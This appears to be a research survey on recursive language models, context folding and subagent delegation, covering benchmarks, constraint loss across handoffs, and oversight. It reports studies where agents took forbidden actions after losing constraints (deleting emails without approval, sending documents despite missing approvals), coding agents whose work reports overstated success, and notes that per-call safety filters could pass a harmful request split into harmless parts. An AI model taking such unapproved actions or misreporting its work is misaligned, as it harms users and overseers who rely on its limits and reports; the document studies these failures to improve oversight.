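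The skill transferred much less when the new tasks had a different structure. Zhang and colleagues took RLMs trained on the six short tasks and tested them on eight harder benchmarks. The table shows average scores.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading directly | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| RLM, before training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| RLM, reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
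| RLM, reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
| RLM, imitating runs on synthetic tasks | | 58.5 |

For the weaker model, training on the short tasks raised the RLM only to the level of the untrained model reading the input directly. One benchmark, LongReason, accounted for more than half of the seven-point gain. The stronger model gained 2.4 points, mostly on OOLONG-Real, which comes from the same test suite as one of the training tasks. Its average gain on the other seven benchmarks was 0.8 points.

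The same training also changed the two models' use of subcalls in different ways. The share of runs with at least one subcall fell from 49.5% to 35.8% for the weaker model. It stayed about the same for the stronger model, but that model's average number of subcalls rose from 87 to 214.

Zhang and colleagues built practice tasks for each of the eight benchmarks to improve results on them. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples from the benchmark and had it find a program to solve them. It then created new tasks with different content that the same program would solve. In some of these tasks, subcalls returned prepared answers instead of running a model, which reduced the compute needed for practice.

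Qwen3.8-27B then learned to imitate successful runs, most of them by the root alone. The resulting model, RLM-27B, scored 58.5 and took 6.5 turns per task, down from 18.4. It made at least one subcall in 97.4% of runs, up from 43.2%. This is good evidence that a root can practise on artificial content with fake children and then work with real content and real children. We can't conclude from it that a model will find the right way to divide an unfamiliar task, because Opus 5.5 had worked out a suitable program for each benchmark in advance.

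Another experiment tested whether RLM-27B could combine skills it already had. Zhang and colleagues chose 87 tasks it solved 97.5% of the time and chained them in groups of four, so that each correct answer unlocked the next task. If earlier tasks didn't affect later ones, it should have completed about 90% of the chains with one attempt at each task. It completed only 55.2%, even with two attempts at each.

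The model had tried to solve all four tasks in one root trajectory, and its history grew. A hint to pass the remaining tasks to a new RLM lowered the result to 47.2%. Training on examples of this recursion raised it to 77.5%. The same training lowered the result for Qwen3.8-27B, which hadn't learned the individual tasks, from 19.3% to 9.9%. Recursion thus helped a model combine its skills only after it had been trained on both the individual tasks and the recursion.

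These RLMs could call other RLMs without a depth limit, but the main experiments used depth 1, which Zhang and colleagues consider just as expressive. This seems to contradict the theorem about fixed depth. The two probably differ because an RLM's variables can hold far more than its active context, whereas text that the harness stores during a call counts towards the theorem's limit.

### When the wrong strategy carries over

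If a harness makes different tasks look alike to the root, the root might also apply a familiar strategy where it doesn't work. Hurley tested this for Braintrust, which sells AI evaluation software, using pairs of tasks about the same emails. In COUNT, the root has to find how many emails have a certain property, so it can add up the counts from separate slices. In SENDERS, it has to find how many different people sent emails. If Alice appears in two slices, adding the counts includes her twice.

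Hurley compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with a version trained for use in an RLM. If training led the model to use the adding strategy on SENDERS, where it is wrong, the trained model should lose accuracy on SENDERS relative to COUNT and more often count the same person twice. The table shows accuracy on 13 pairs of tasks, run with two random seeds.

| Seed | COUNT, untrained | COUNT, trained | SENDERS, untrained | SENDERS, trained | Change on SENDERS minus change on COUNT |
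|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 84.6% | −7.7 points |
| 1 | 46.2% | 84.6% | 76.9% | 69.2% | −46.2 points |

The second seed is weaker evidence of harm than it looks by itself. The tasks were identical, and most of the difference came from the trained model doing better on COUNT. On SENDERS, it got only one more task wrong than the untrained model. Each model gave answers that matched double-counting in two of 13 tasks with the first seed and one of 13 with the second.

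Hurley concludes that the experiment neither shows the effect nor rules it out. It had so few tasks that it would probably have missed all but a very large increase in double-counting. An early version was too hard for either model. Hurley then labelled each email with its sender, which made the distinct names easy to collect. The hypothesis also depends on the root treating the two tasks as alike, which Hurley did not measure.

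For a better test, Hurley suggests using only SENDERS and arranging the same emails in two ways. One arrangement puts all of a person's emails in the same slice, so adding the counts works, and the other spreads them across slices, so it doesn't. The difficulty of reading each email would stay the same.

A learned strategy can also persist where it no longer works even when there is no misleading resemblance between two tasks. This happened with Pi's fixed portions and with the single agent's keyword searches in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, where the task stayed the same and only the length of the text or the window changed.

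## What happens to instructions, errors and oversight when a call returns only its result?

A procedure that works at any length makes more calls as a task grows. In each call, the parent selects what to tell the child, and the child selects what to report back. The parent may therefore leave out an instruction or fail to notice an error in the child's work.

### What a child knows of the original task

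Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a service failed and repair it, but tells the agent not to change `config.yaml`.

In context folding, every branch inherits the main thread, which begins with the user's request. A branch that repairs the service therefore has the ban in its context even if its own prompt doesn't repeat it. But if a branch discovers something new, such as a comment that warns against editing `deploy.sh` by hand, the main thread and later branches get that information only if the return message includes it.

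A child in an RLM or in *Recursive Agent Optimization* (RAO) starts with a fresh context. In RAO's test on long transcripts, the function that starts a child gives it only a goal and a piece of text. If the goal is only "repair the service", a child with access to the files could break a ban on editing `config.yaml` while following its own instructions exactly. A plain RLM child at depth 1 only answers a question, so it can't edit anything. It may propose a change to `config.yaml`, but a root that has been told about the ban can reject the proposal.

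In the basic algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, even the root receives only the opening characters of the prompt. A constraint halfway through a long prompt therefore stays out of every context until the root's code or a child call comes across it.

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are closer to RAO than to folding. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), a delegation benchmark, their subagents work in isolated contexts with restricted tools. Restricting tools can enforce some constraints without instructions, since a subagent that can't write files can't change `config.yaml`.

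Other constraints depend on the parent's wording, and models often misjudge what information a child needs. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested 27 models on writing prompts for agents that work together. Some prompts left out background that the recipient needed, and others put the instruction to read a file inside that file. In one arrangement with two similar handoff instructions, the models gave one to the wrong agent in 23.7% of cases and the other in 26.6%.

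### Ten handoffs in a row

Suppose each parent passes the ban on to its child with probability 0.95. If the handoffs are independent, the probability that it survives ten in a row is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Chains of this length do occur. RAO's agents delegated up to ten levels deep on the hardest crafting tasks.

The number of calls that lose a constraint also depends on how the calls are arranged. In a chain, a constraint lost at the third handoff is missing from every call below it. If one root call writes separate instructions for ten children, the chance that all ten receive the constraint is again 0.60, but on average 9.5 of them do.

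The handoffs are often not independent. When an RLM's root starts its children in a loop, the code usually builds all their instructions from one template, so either every child gets the constraint, with probability 0.95, or none does. A folding agent avoids the chain of handoffs because each branch has the user's original words.

Independence also fails when some constraints are easier to lose than others. Salle and colleagues measured this for compaction, where each summary builds on the one before. Their agents had to rebuild a program without its source code, under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 rules and the tenth lacked 1.93. If every summary had kept each remaining rule at the same rate as the first, about 69%, the tenth would have lacked 2.92. A rule that survived the first summary was therefore more likely than average to survive the next.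 This may be partly because the models differed so much. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 rules on average, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked only 0.51.

### How often constraints get lost

Most of the measurements concern compaction, not folding or subcalls. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions where users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries that followed omitted 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge model. They omitted 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the limits on what to leave alone. The ban on changing `config.yaml` is a limit of this last kind. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps mainly the information required to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions.

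*Lost in Context Compaction* inserted user constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens or more and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Summaries of shorter histories kept far more, up to about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one dataset. If return messages behave the same way, short branches should lose fewer constraints than long ones, but the study didn't test branches.

Losing a constraint doesn't always lead to a violation. In the same study's email experiment, the agent deleted emails without approval in none of the 100 sessions before compaction, but in 30 of them afterwards. The summary had dropped the user's instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent violated it in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept it (8%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, violations fell to 13 in 100.

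A folding agent keeps the user's request in its main thread, so these rates don't apply to it unless the harness also compacts that thread. They are more relevant to return messages, because the model writing one also has to judge what will matter later.

Two studies measured handoffs between agents directly. In one, *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models had to build working agents for businesses. An orchestrator gathered the client's requirements, then wrote instructions for a coding subagent that saw nothing else. In about 10% of builds, the instructions omitted the exact names of the program's input or output fields. Weaker models omitted them more often, and the strongest never did.

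Such a small omission can make a whole program useless. In one build, Claude Haiku 4.5's program expected a field called `message`, but the benchmark supplied `messages`, so the program failed before the first test. Srivastava and colleagues don't say whether the handoff caused that error.

A handoff can also mention a constraint but no longer present it as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model call reviewed an invented office task and identified a missing approval that should block an action. A second call wrote the handoff, and a third chose an action from the handoff without access to the original rules. In one case, the handoff described the approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the work, and the third call sent the document.

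Handoffs that copied the reviewer's finding always preserved the block, and the third call never took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of handoffs weakened or lost the block, and 31.9% of cases ended in a forbidden action. These percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, because Sun, Wang and colleagues designed the handoffs to put pressure on the constraint and instructed the third call to treat mere caveats as non-binding.

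### Errors that look like answers

A child's wrong answer often has the same form as a right one. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the parent can't see the work behind an answer. They asked four models from 2025 for simple facts, such as the release years of five books. In one set-up, a single agent searched the web itself. In the others, a parent without web access was either allowed or required to send each question to a fresh copy of the same model, and received only the copy's final answer. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

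| | Facts from before the models' training cutoff | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Delegation optional | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Delegation required | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation made little difference on older facts but lowered scores by about ten points on newer ones. One reason is that parents added wrong details to their instructions. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a novel from 2026, GPT-5 told the child to find the release year of a song with that title. The child correctly answered 2015, and the parent had no sign that anything was wrong. A folding branch would have had the full list of titles in its context, which might have shown that the user meant a book.

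In another case, GPT-5 told a child that *The Calamity Club*, also a novel from 2026, was a film. The correct book appeared three times in the child's search results, but the child guessed 1913 and the parent adopted the guess. The parent could have corrected the error if it had seen the search results, but it received only the year.

A parent call also receives no information about failed searches unless the child includes it in its result. When a website blocked access to a page, the single agent answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% under required delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The affected questions differed between set-ups, so the gap may not be due to delegation alone.

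Reports can also contain false claims about the work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Of a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. One agent reported that it had fixed a database by adding code to create the missing tables, but the code discarded every command it was supposed to run.

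These agents were reporting to users rather than to parent calls, often on long stretches of work, so the rate for a short return message could be quite different. But unlike a user, a parent often can't try out the result.

The damage from a wrong answer depends on how the parent combines it with others. One wrong count usually makes a total wrong. If the root asks 50 children whether their slice of the log contains a disk warning, and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The root can check an alarm by reading the lines it refers to, but if a child misses a warning, the root doesn't know where to look. The parent's own mistakes can spread further. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a bad division of the task affects every agent below, since they generally can't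 see the full task.

### What helps

The best-supported remedy for lost constraints is to copy them separately rather than rely on a summary to keep them. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a small model read each user message and added any constraint to a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. The lists kept between 90.3% and 95.1% of the constraints. When a model then had to choose between two answers, it picked the one that respected the constraint 93.4% to 96.3% of the time, compared with about 54% with the summary alone. An RLM's root could similarly use code to add the user's constraints to every child's instructions.

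A handoff that passes on a constraint has to state what the constraint requires. Sun, Wang and colleagues gave each of 64 damaged handoffs to two models. Restoring the full description of the block, including what was missing, who could supply it and what the agent could do instead, reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Restoring everything except the explicit instruction to stop reduced them to 7.0%.

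A parent call can correct an answer by rereading the source if there is some sign that the answer may be wrong. Access to the source isn't enough, because an agent that has lost a constraint may have nothing left in its context that prompts it to look. Salle and colleagues saved the agent's full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This didn't improve scores on any of their benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

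Code can check some results without judgement. A script can compare `config.yaml` before and after a child runs, or confirm that the children's counts add up to the number of lines in the log. A script also caught all the contradictory memos in *LongHarness Bench*. But code can't check whether a child understood a sentence correctly, and the root usually calls a model because the task requires that kind of understanding.

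Repeating a call helps if the errors are independent. If a child is right 80% of the time, the majority answer of three calls is right about 90% of the time:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If the mistake comes from the parent's instructions, all three children are likely to make it. Three children looking for the song would all have answered 2015. Running the entire RLM again, as Alizadeh and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the root writes new instructions.

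Models don't seem to single out wrong answers when they repeat calls. In experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues, parents repeated 6.6% of calls about older facts and 8.6% of calls about newer ones. The rates were nearly the same, 6.4% and 8.8%, for calls whose answers were already correct. Parents were more selective when they openly disputed answers, disputing about 3% of all answers but only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct ones. But they disputed too few answers to catch most errors. Stojanovska and colleagues also told children to report failed searches and told models not to repeat equivalent queries, but both instructions brought only limited gains.

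### What a reviewer can see

After a child call returns, its work is either removed from the parent's context or was never there, but the harness can still record it. Training in RAO and in Sun and colleagues' work already relies on such records, and a human reviewer could read them after a task.

The root's transcript contains only a small part of the work. In the publication search that Sun and colleagues describe, someone who read only the folded main thread would see about 6% of the text. An RLM's root transcript shows the code that started the children, but often only the beginning of what that code printed. To learn why a child gave a certain answer, a reviewer needs the child's own record.

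An automated reviewer can read much more, and there is some evidence that this works. Yang, He and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions and their results. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Both versions had the full record, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse a reviewer would do with only the report, which is roughly the limitation FoldGRPO's scope judge works under.

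Checking only the final outcome can miss a damaged handoff. In another experiment by Sun, Wang and colleagues, the model received the same damaged handoffs plus an instruction to check for authorization. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs still weakened or omitted the block. Another agent that later used these handoffs without the extra instruction could still take forbidden actions.

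Reviewing each call separately can also miss violations of the user's original request. If an RAO parent leaves the ban on changing `config.yaml` out of the child's instructions, a child that edits the file to repair the service has done its assigned task and can get full marks. A reviewer has to compare the child's actions with the original request, which the child never received, to detect the violation.

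## Are the calls delegated workers or a form of working memory?

Researchers describe child calls both as delegated workers and as a form of working memory, often in the same paper. The two descriptions explain a mistake differently when, for example, a child edits `config.yaml` because its parent didn't pass on the rule against editing it. If the child is a delegated worker, it did what it was told and the fault lies in its instructions, but if parent and child are one agent managing its own memory, that agent has forgotten a rule.

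Sun and colleagues describe context folding both as a kind of multi-agent system, in which the main agent creates sub-agents as needed, and as a "learnable summarization mechanism aligned with sub-task boundaries". Gandhi and colleagues train agents to delegate, but the first advantage they list is that fresh contexts expand an agent's "effective working memory". Prime Intellect presents the RLM as the simplest and most flexible method of context folding, and says in the same post that the children perform work for the root.

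In Prime Intellect's version, only the children can use tools such as web search. This apparent division of labour serves to manage memory. Opening one web page can return tens of thousands of tokens, and leaving tool use to the children keeps those tokens out of the root's context.

### Two definitions

In psychology, working memory is the information a person keeps active for the current task, such as the carried digit in mental arithmetic. Its capacity is limited, and its contents fade unless the person keeps attending to them.

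The nearest equivalent of working memory in a language model is the active context. It has a limited size, holds only what the harness sends again at each step, and serves the current task. *PRO-LONG* (2026), a paper on memory for agents that play long games, separates an agent's "accessed" state, which is in its context at a given call, from its "accessible" state, which it can reach only through tools. A server log in a variable is accessible, so it is more like a notebook than working memory. On the memory reading, a call manages the active context by processing some text elsewhere, which leaves room in the parent's context for what the parent needs next.

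Delegation involves an assigned goal, separate execution and a reported result. If the calls are delegated workers, each child call's instructions define its own goal, which it can achieve even if the parent fails.

The two readings lead to different expectations:

| Question | If calls are working memory | If calls are delegated work |
|---|---|---|
| Does storing the text outside the context do as well without subcalls? | Often | No, because the work remains to be done |
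| Do calls help when everything fits in the window? | Little or not at all | Yes |
| Can another model answer the call? | No, because it lacks the parent's state | Yes |
| Is the child rewarded for its own subtask? | No, only for the parent's success | Yes |
| Do calls run at the same time? | No, they belong to one line of work | Yes, if the subtasks are independent |

### Storage without subcalls

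At recursion depth 0, an RLM's root has the prompt in a variable and can run code on it, but it can't call a model. The table compares this with depth 1. The original scores are from Zhang and colleagues. Alizadeh and colleagues did the replication, but didn't test OOLONG-Pairs.

| | GPT-5, depth 0 | GPT-5, depth 1 | Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA, original | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
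| CodeQA, replication | 65.2 | 59.5 | 53.8 | 59.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, original | 88.0 | 91.3 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, replication | 89.7 | 86.0 | 36.3 | 37.1 |
| OOLONG, original | 36.0 | 56.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG, replication | 50.5 | 53.0 | 39.1 | 45.7 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, original | 43.9 | 58.0 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

On three of the four benchmarks, most of the RLM's advantage over GPT-5 came from storage and code. Without self-calls (depth 0), the RLM achieved 89% of depth 1's improvement over direct reading on CodeQA, 96% on BrowseComp-Plus and 76% on OOLONG-Pairs.

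OOLONG is the exception. GPT-5 scored 44.0 when it read the text directly, 36.0 at depth 0, and 56.0 with subcalls. Zhang and colleagues report that without subcalls, the root had to resort to keywords to label the entries. Prime Intellect's tests fit this explanation. On a version of OOLONG that supplies the labels, its RLM never made a subcall and got perfect scores at every length using regular expressions.

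The replication makes the size of the OOLONG effect doubtful. The two studies report similar GPT-5 scores with subcalls (56.0 and 53.0) but very different scores without them (36.0 and 50.5). On CodeQA, their results conflict for both models on whether subcalls help or hurt. The replication is probably more reliable here because its score of 59.5 must be an average over several runs, since a single run of 50 multiple-choice questions can't produce it. When Alizadeh and colleagues added their method for choosing among eight runs, GPT-5 again did better without subcalls on CodeQA (74.1 against 68.9) and BrowseComp-Plus (94.6 against 92.4), and worse on OOLONG (60.7 against 65.5). They conclude that recursion isn't the main source of the RLM's performance.

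Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt as well as the subcalls. The depth 1 prompt strongly encourages calls and includes examples of splitting a text and sending each piece to a model, while the depth 0 prompt has an example of keyword search. They found that such examples greatly affect both the OOLONG score and the root's first attempt at dividing the task, so the examples may account for part of the gap. The harness also cuts off long printouts, so a depth 0 root can't easily read a whole OOLONG input.

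Training both agents removes the problem with the examples. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (RAO), the single agent on OOLONG-Real also had the text in a variable and could not make subcalls. It did worse than the recursive agent, but its short training window biased that comparison.

Subcalls therefore seem to matter when the text has to be understood and the root can't read all of it. This counts against treating a call as only storage. A variable returns exactly what the root stored in it, but a child call can return something that was never in its text, like the nuclear "magic numbers" in Wang's test. This is a weaker objection to comparing calls with working memory, since people also process what they hold there.

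### Calls when everything fits

If calls only free up space in the context window, they should stop helping once the window is large enough. Sun and colleagues' results for context folding roughly match this prediction. Without training, a plain agent with ten times the window beat the folding agent on both of their benchmarks. After both agents received the same GRPO training, the folding agent answered four more of the 150 research questions than the plain agent and solved five fewer of the 500 coding tasks.

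RAO's crafting game gave the opposite result. The recursive agent had a large lead on hard tasks even though the single agent had all the context it needed. This is ambiguous evidence for delegation, because context rot can make a memory aid useful even when the context window has plenty of room. GPT-5, for example, did badly on OOLONG-Pairs even though the inputs fit easily in its window.

Extra work may also explain part of the recursive agent's lead in crafting. On the hard tasks that both agents solved, it took 694 steps in total and the single agent took 252. Another difference is that the recursive agent practised on its own subtasks during training, which could have made it better at crafting even if it made no calls in the test.

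To separate the effect of clean context from that of delegation, one would keep the subtasks, clear the context after each one, and change only who does the work. *Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its agent marks the start of a subtask, does the work itself and submits a result, which replaces the details in its context. Unlike in Sun and colleagues' design, subtasks can contain further subtasks. In one example, the agent is updating a parser and opens a subtask to check that the code compiles. The check might take many steps, but afterwards the context holds only the unfinished work on the parser and the message that the code compiles.

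They built this into Codex and compared it with ordinary Codex and with a version that delegates subtasks to recursive subagents. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of successive changes to software projects.

| | Milestones completed, out of 98 | Cost relative to Spine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Codex | 14 | 1.5 |
| Recursive subagents | 17 | 3.8 |
| Spine | 19 | 1.0 |

The difference between 17 and 19 could easily be chance, but the difference in cost is large. In one milestone, the parent tried to create a subagent 14 times, hit the limit on subagents three times, and issued 12 commands to wait for results. If the benefit came from separate workers, the subagents should have been clearly ahead. For coding work in which each step depends on the last, the benefit seems to come from clearing the context, with the extra agents mostly adding cost.

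The comparison is not fully controlled, because an agent that carries out a subtask itself also inherits the earlier context and can reuse its KV cache, while a subagent has to be briefed. Spine can still use other agents for independent tasks that can run in parallel. But Spine shows that a harness can set where a subtask begins and ends without also determining which agent does it.

### Another model as the child

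By one standard, the children of an RLM are workers, because other models with the right skills can replace them, while part of a person's working memory can't be replaced with part of someone else's. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer GPT-5's calls because it offered a good balance between ability and cost. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator likewise works with frozen copies of an earlier version of itself.

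A folding branch is harder to hand to another model. The other model could read the main thread as text, but it would have to reprocess all of it, because only the model that produced a KV cache can use it. Sun and colleagues also trained the main thread and the branches together as one policy. RAO's agents are also copies of one model, but its child agents start from written instructions that another model could follow. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that future work try mixing different models, with strong models supervising small specialists or the reverse.

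Being able to swap in another model is weaker evidence of delegation than it seems, because this also works for compaction, which is plainly a way of managing memory. In the CompactionRL experiment, other models wrote the summaries for GLM-4.7-Flash, and one of them did it better than GLM itself. In both this experiment and the RLM, the text contains the necessary information, so another model that receives it can do the job.

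What the child can do may matter more than which model it is. Lumer and Paul ask whether the unit of recursion should be a model call without tools or a complete agent. A call without tools turns one text into another, and the root could in principle do the same by reading the text itself. A child with its own files and tools is much better described as "separate execution", because it can change things outside any context and those changes remain after the harness discards its history.

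### What the reward measures

RAO comes closest to treating children as workers. Its training objective gives every level of calls the same weight:

$$J = \frac{J_0 + J_1 + \cdots + J_D}{D+1}$$

Here $J_0$ is the average reward on the original tasks, and each later term is the average reward on the subtasks the model creates at that depth. With one level of children, subtasks get half the weight, whether or not they helped the root. A pure memory objective would contain only $J_0$.

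The other designs don't reward children in this way. Zhang and colleagues train only the root of an RLM, and AsyncThink gives the organizer and its workers the same reward. FoldGRPO combines an outcome reward for the whole task with a scope penalty based on the branch's assignment.

The standards conflict when a branch that was asked only for network errors leaves out the disk warning. The branch did its job as a worker, and the main thread's request was too narrow, but it failed as a memory because it lost information the task needed.

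A separate reward for the child doesn't by itself imply delegation. FoldAct and RECAP both treat summaries as memory, yet FoldAct gives summaries their own reward, and RECAP rewards a summary for leaving the model's later behaviour unchanged. In RAO, Gandhi and colleagues allow the root's success to be used as the child's reward when nothing can check the subtask. In their ablation, children still learned from the root's reward, though less well. So the reward shows how researchers chose to train a call, which may depend on whether they could check its result.

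### One at a time or together

Calls that run at the same time resemble delegated workers more than working memory, which serves one activity at a time. In RAO's crafting game, 83.9% of subagent calls ran concurrently, compared with only 1.6% in DeepDive, RAO's web research test.

Both figures come from the same base model, Qwen3-4B, and the same kind of harness, so the difference between them mainly reflects the tasks. A crafting agent can make two ingredients separately. One DeepDive question leads from a historic state in Southeast Asia to its last ruler, then to a legend connected with him, then to the release year of a film based on the legend. A child call can't look for the film until another has found the legend. People also delegate work that has to be done in order, so the 1.6% doesn't show that DeepDive's calls are a form of memory.

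The harness also affects whether calls run in parallel. Zhang and colleagues ran all calls in sequence for simplicity. Prime Intellect's harness can send a batch of calls at once, but GPT-5-mini didn't always use this option. Sun and colleagues say their system differs from ordinary multi-agent systems in that the main thread and branch take turns, although their parallel variant scored about the same.

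A more useful question is whether the calls could run at the same time without changing their instructions. The system prompt that Zhang and colleagues give GPT-5 includes examples of calls that could and calls that couldn't. In one, the code sends each piece of a text to a model with the same question, and the order doesn't matter. In another, the code goes through a book section by section and gives each call the notes from earlier sections. Those notes work much like a running memory, even though a new call reads each section. The same RLM can use its calls either way, depending on the program its root writes.

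### How the designs compare

The table summarises the designs on all five questions. A dash means that none of the experiments above bears on the question.

| | Context folding | RLM, depth 1 | Kimi K2.5 | RAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does storage alone do as well? | – | Often, but not on OOLONG | – | Not on OOLONG-Real |
| Do calls help when everything fits? | Hardly | On OOLONG, but not in general | – | Yes, in the crafting game |
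| Can another model answer? | – | Yes | Yes, an earlier version | – |
| Is the child rewarded for its own subtask? | Partly, through the scope penalty | No, children aren't trained | No, children are frozen | Yes |
| Do calls run at the same time? | Only in one variant | They could, but not in the original tests | Yes | 83.9% or 1.6%, depending on the task |

Context folding is closest to working memory. A branch can still read the main thread, uses the same model, and is usually the only one active in the context until it returns. Kimi K2.5 and RAO are closer to delegation. The RLM falls between the two because the code determines what each call receives and what happens to its answer.

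### Is it only a difference of description?

For the stack-based recursive model, the two readings describe the same process. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* defines it both as one model that always reads the top of a stack of contexts, which sounds like memory, and as a function that calls itself, which sounds like delegation. The two definitions are equivalent and produce the same tokens.

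Yang and colleagues put this more generally. They represent the whole history as a sequence $x$ and use a function $\Pi$ to pick out what the model can see, so that its next output is drawn from

$$\pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid \Pi(x)\big)$$

For recursion, $\Pi(x)$ is the active frame. Retrieval, compaction and a sliding window, which keeps only the latest tokens, are other choices of $\Pi$. The only condition is that $\Pi(\Pi(x)) = \Pi(x)$, so applying the function to an already reduced context changes nothing. In this framework, a child is the same predictor as its parent, run on the context that $\Pi$ selects.

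But the two descriptions are equivalent only if one fixed model answers every call, one call at a time, and the calls have no effects other than the text they return. When any of these conditions fails, the difference is more than a matter of wording. If GPT-5-mini answers GPT-5's calls, two different models are making predictions. If two child calls edit the same file at once, the result can depend on which finishes first. If training rewards child calls for their own subtasks, it produces different weights from training only on the root call's success.

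A stronger reply is that the difference is one of degree, because some calls have only part of what delegation requires. Sandlund found that GPT-5.4 and two open models sometimes passed the original question to a subagent unchanged. The parent gains only a fresh context from such a call, since the task has not been divided.

*Harness as a Language* (2026) deliberately uses such handovers. When an agent's context window passes a threshold, the harness warns the agent, which then makes a new call with a context built from its own history. The paper calls this "tail-recursive delegation". In programming, a tail-recursive call is the last thing a function does, so the caller has no work left afterwards. The handover is effectively compaction, and the harness was tested against Letta, a memory system that succeeded MemGPT, among other systems.

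*LCM* (2026) describes a harness that doesn't let an agent hand over its whole task in this way. An agent that starts a single subagent has to state which part of the work it is delegating and which part it is keeping, and each further level has to have a narrower scope. This prevents endless chains of agents that pass on the same task. Parallel subagents are exempt because the work is already divided among them, and read-only subagents are exempt because they can't start others.

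The better of the two replies is therefore that the difference is a matter of degree, but designs can't all be placed on a single scale from memory to delegation. Spine gives an agent a clean context without using another worker, and tail-recursive delegation starts another call without dividing the task. It's more informative to say which features a design has than to place it on such a scale.

### Where the goal sits

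How a call gets its goal matters most for control. A folding branch has the user's request in its context and runs on the same weights as the main thread. If it breaks a rule in that request, it has failed to follow an instruction in its own context. Training the shared policy to follow such rules can correct this in every branch.

An RAO child has the same weights as its parent but usually gets its goal from the parent's wording. The same policy acts differently on different instructions, so the two can have different goals. Even a child that reliably follows the text it receives can't follow a ban that the parent left out. In an RLM with GPT-5-mini as the child, the child may also interpret the same sentence differently from the root.

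*SemaClaw* (2026) points out that the connection between a parent and a subagent is basically a prompt. If a request has a fixed format, software can reject it for a missing field, but software can't detect a missing constraint in ordinary language. The parent has to compensate by writing good instructions.

The wording of the instructions matters more with each level of calls. In Sandlund's system, each agent above the lowest level splits its part of a document in half and passes the halves on. The root has to work out which categories the final answer depends on, and the agents in between have to pass that instruction down. Suppose the question is which machine had the most failures in any one hour, but the root asks only for failures by machine. Every child can count correctly, but the agents above can't recover the hourly counts from the totals. Halving a log of one million tokens until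 each part is below 20,000 takes six levels, so the instruction has to be passed down correctly six times.

### What to train and evaluate

If a call is part of an agent's memory, it is natural to evaluate the whole run. A return message is good if the agent can finish the task with it, and testing the branch alone would not show whether it can. The planted-fact test proposed earlier measures memory in this sense, because it has a fixed agent continue from different messages.

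If a call is delegated work, researchers can test each child on the instructions it receives. This is practical for an RLM. For example, they could measure how often GPT-5-mini correctly labels 200 slices with known labels, without running the root. The result would indicate whether to replace the child or train the root.

Neither test checks the parent's instructions. A child can complete every assignment perfectly while the parent keeps assigning the wrong things, and a whole run can succeed despite an instruction that omits a constraint, if that constraint didn't matter that time. When a parent passes the goal to a child, a separate test should compare the child's instruction with the original request, keeping the request fixed and varying the constraints. For folding, the equivalent test should check whether the agent still follows the user's request after many branches.

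The choice also affects safeguards. Zhang and colleagues say that how best to build guardrails for RLMs is highly underexplored. A filter that checks each call separately treats the child as a worker with a complete assignment, and could approve each harmless-looking part of a request that it would have rejected as a whole. A filter that checks only the user's request would miss the new instructions that the root writes afterward.
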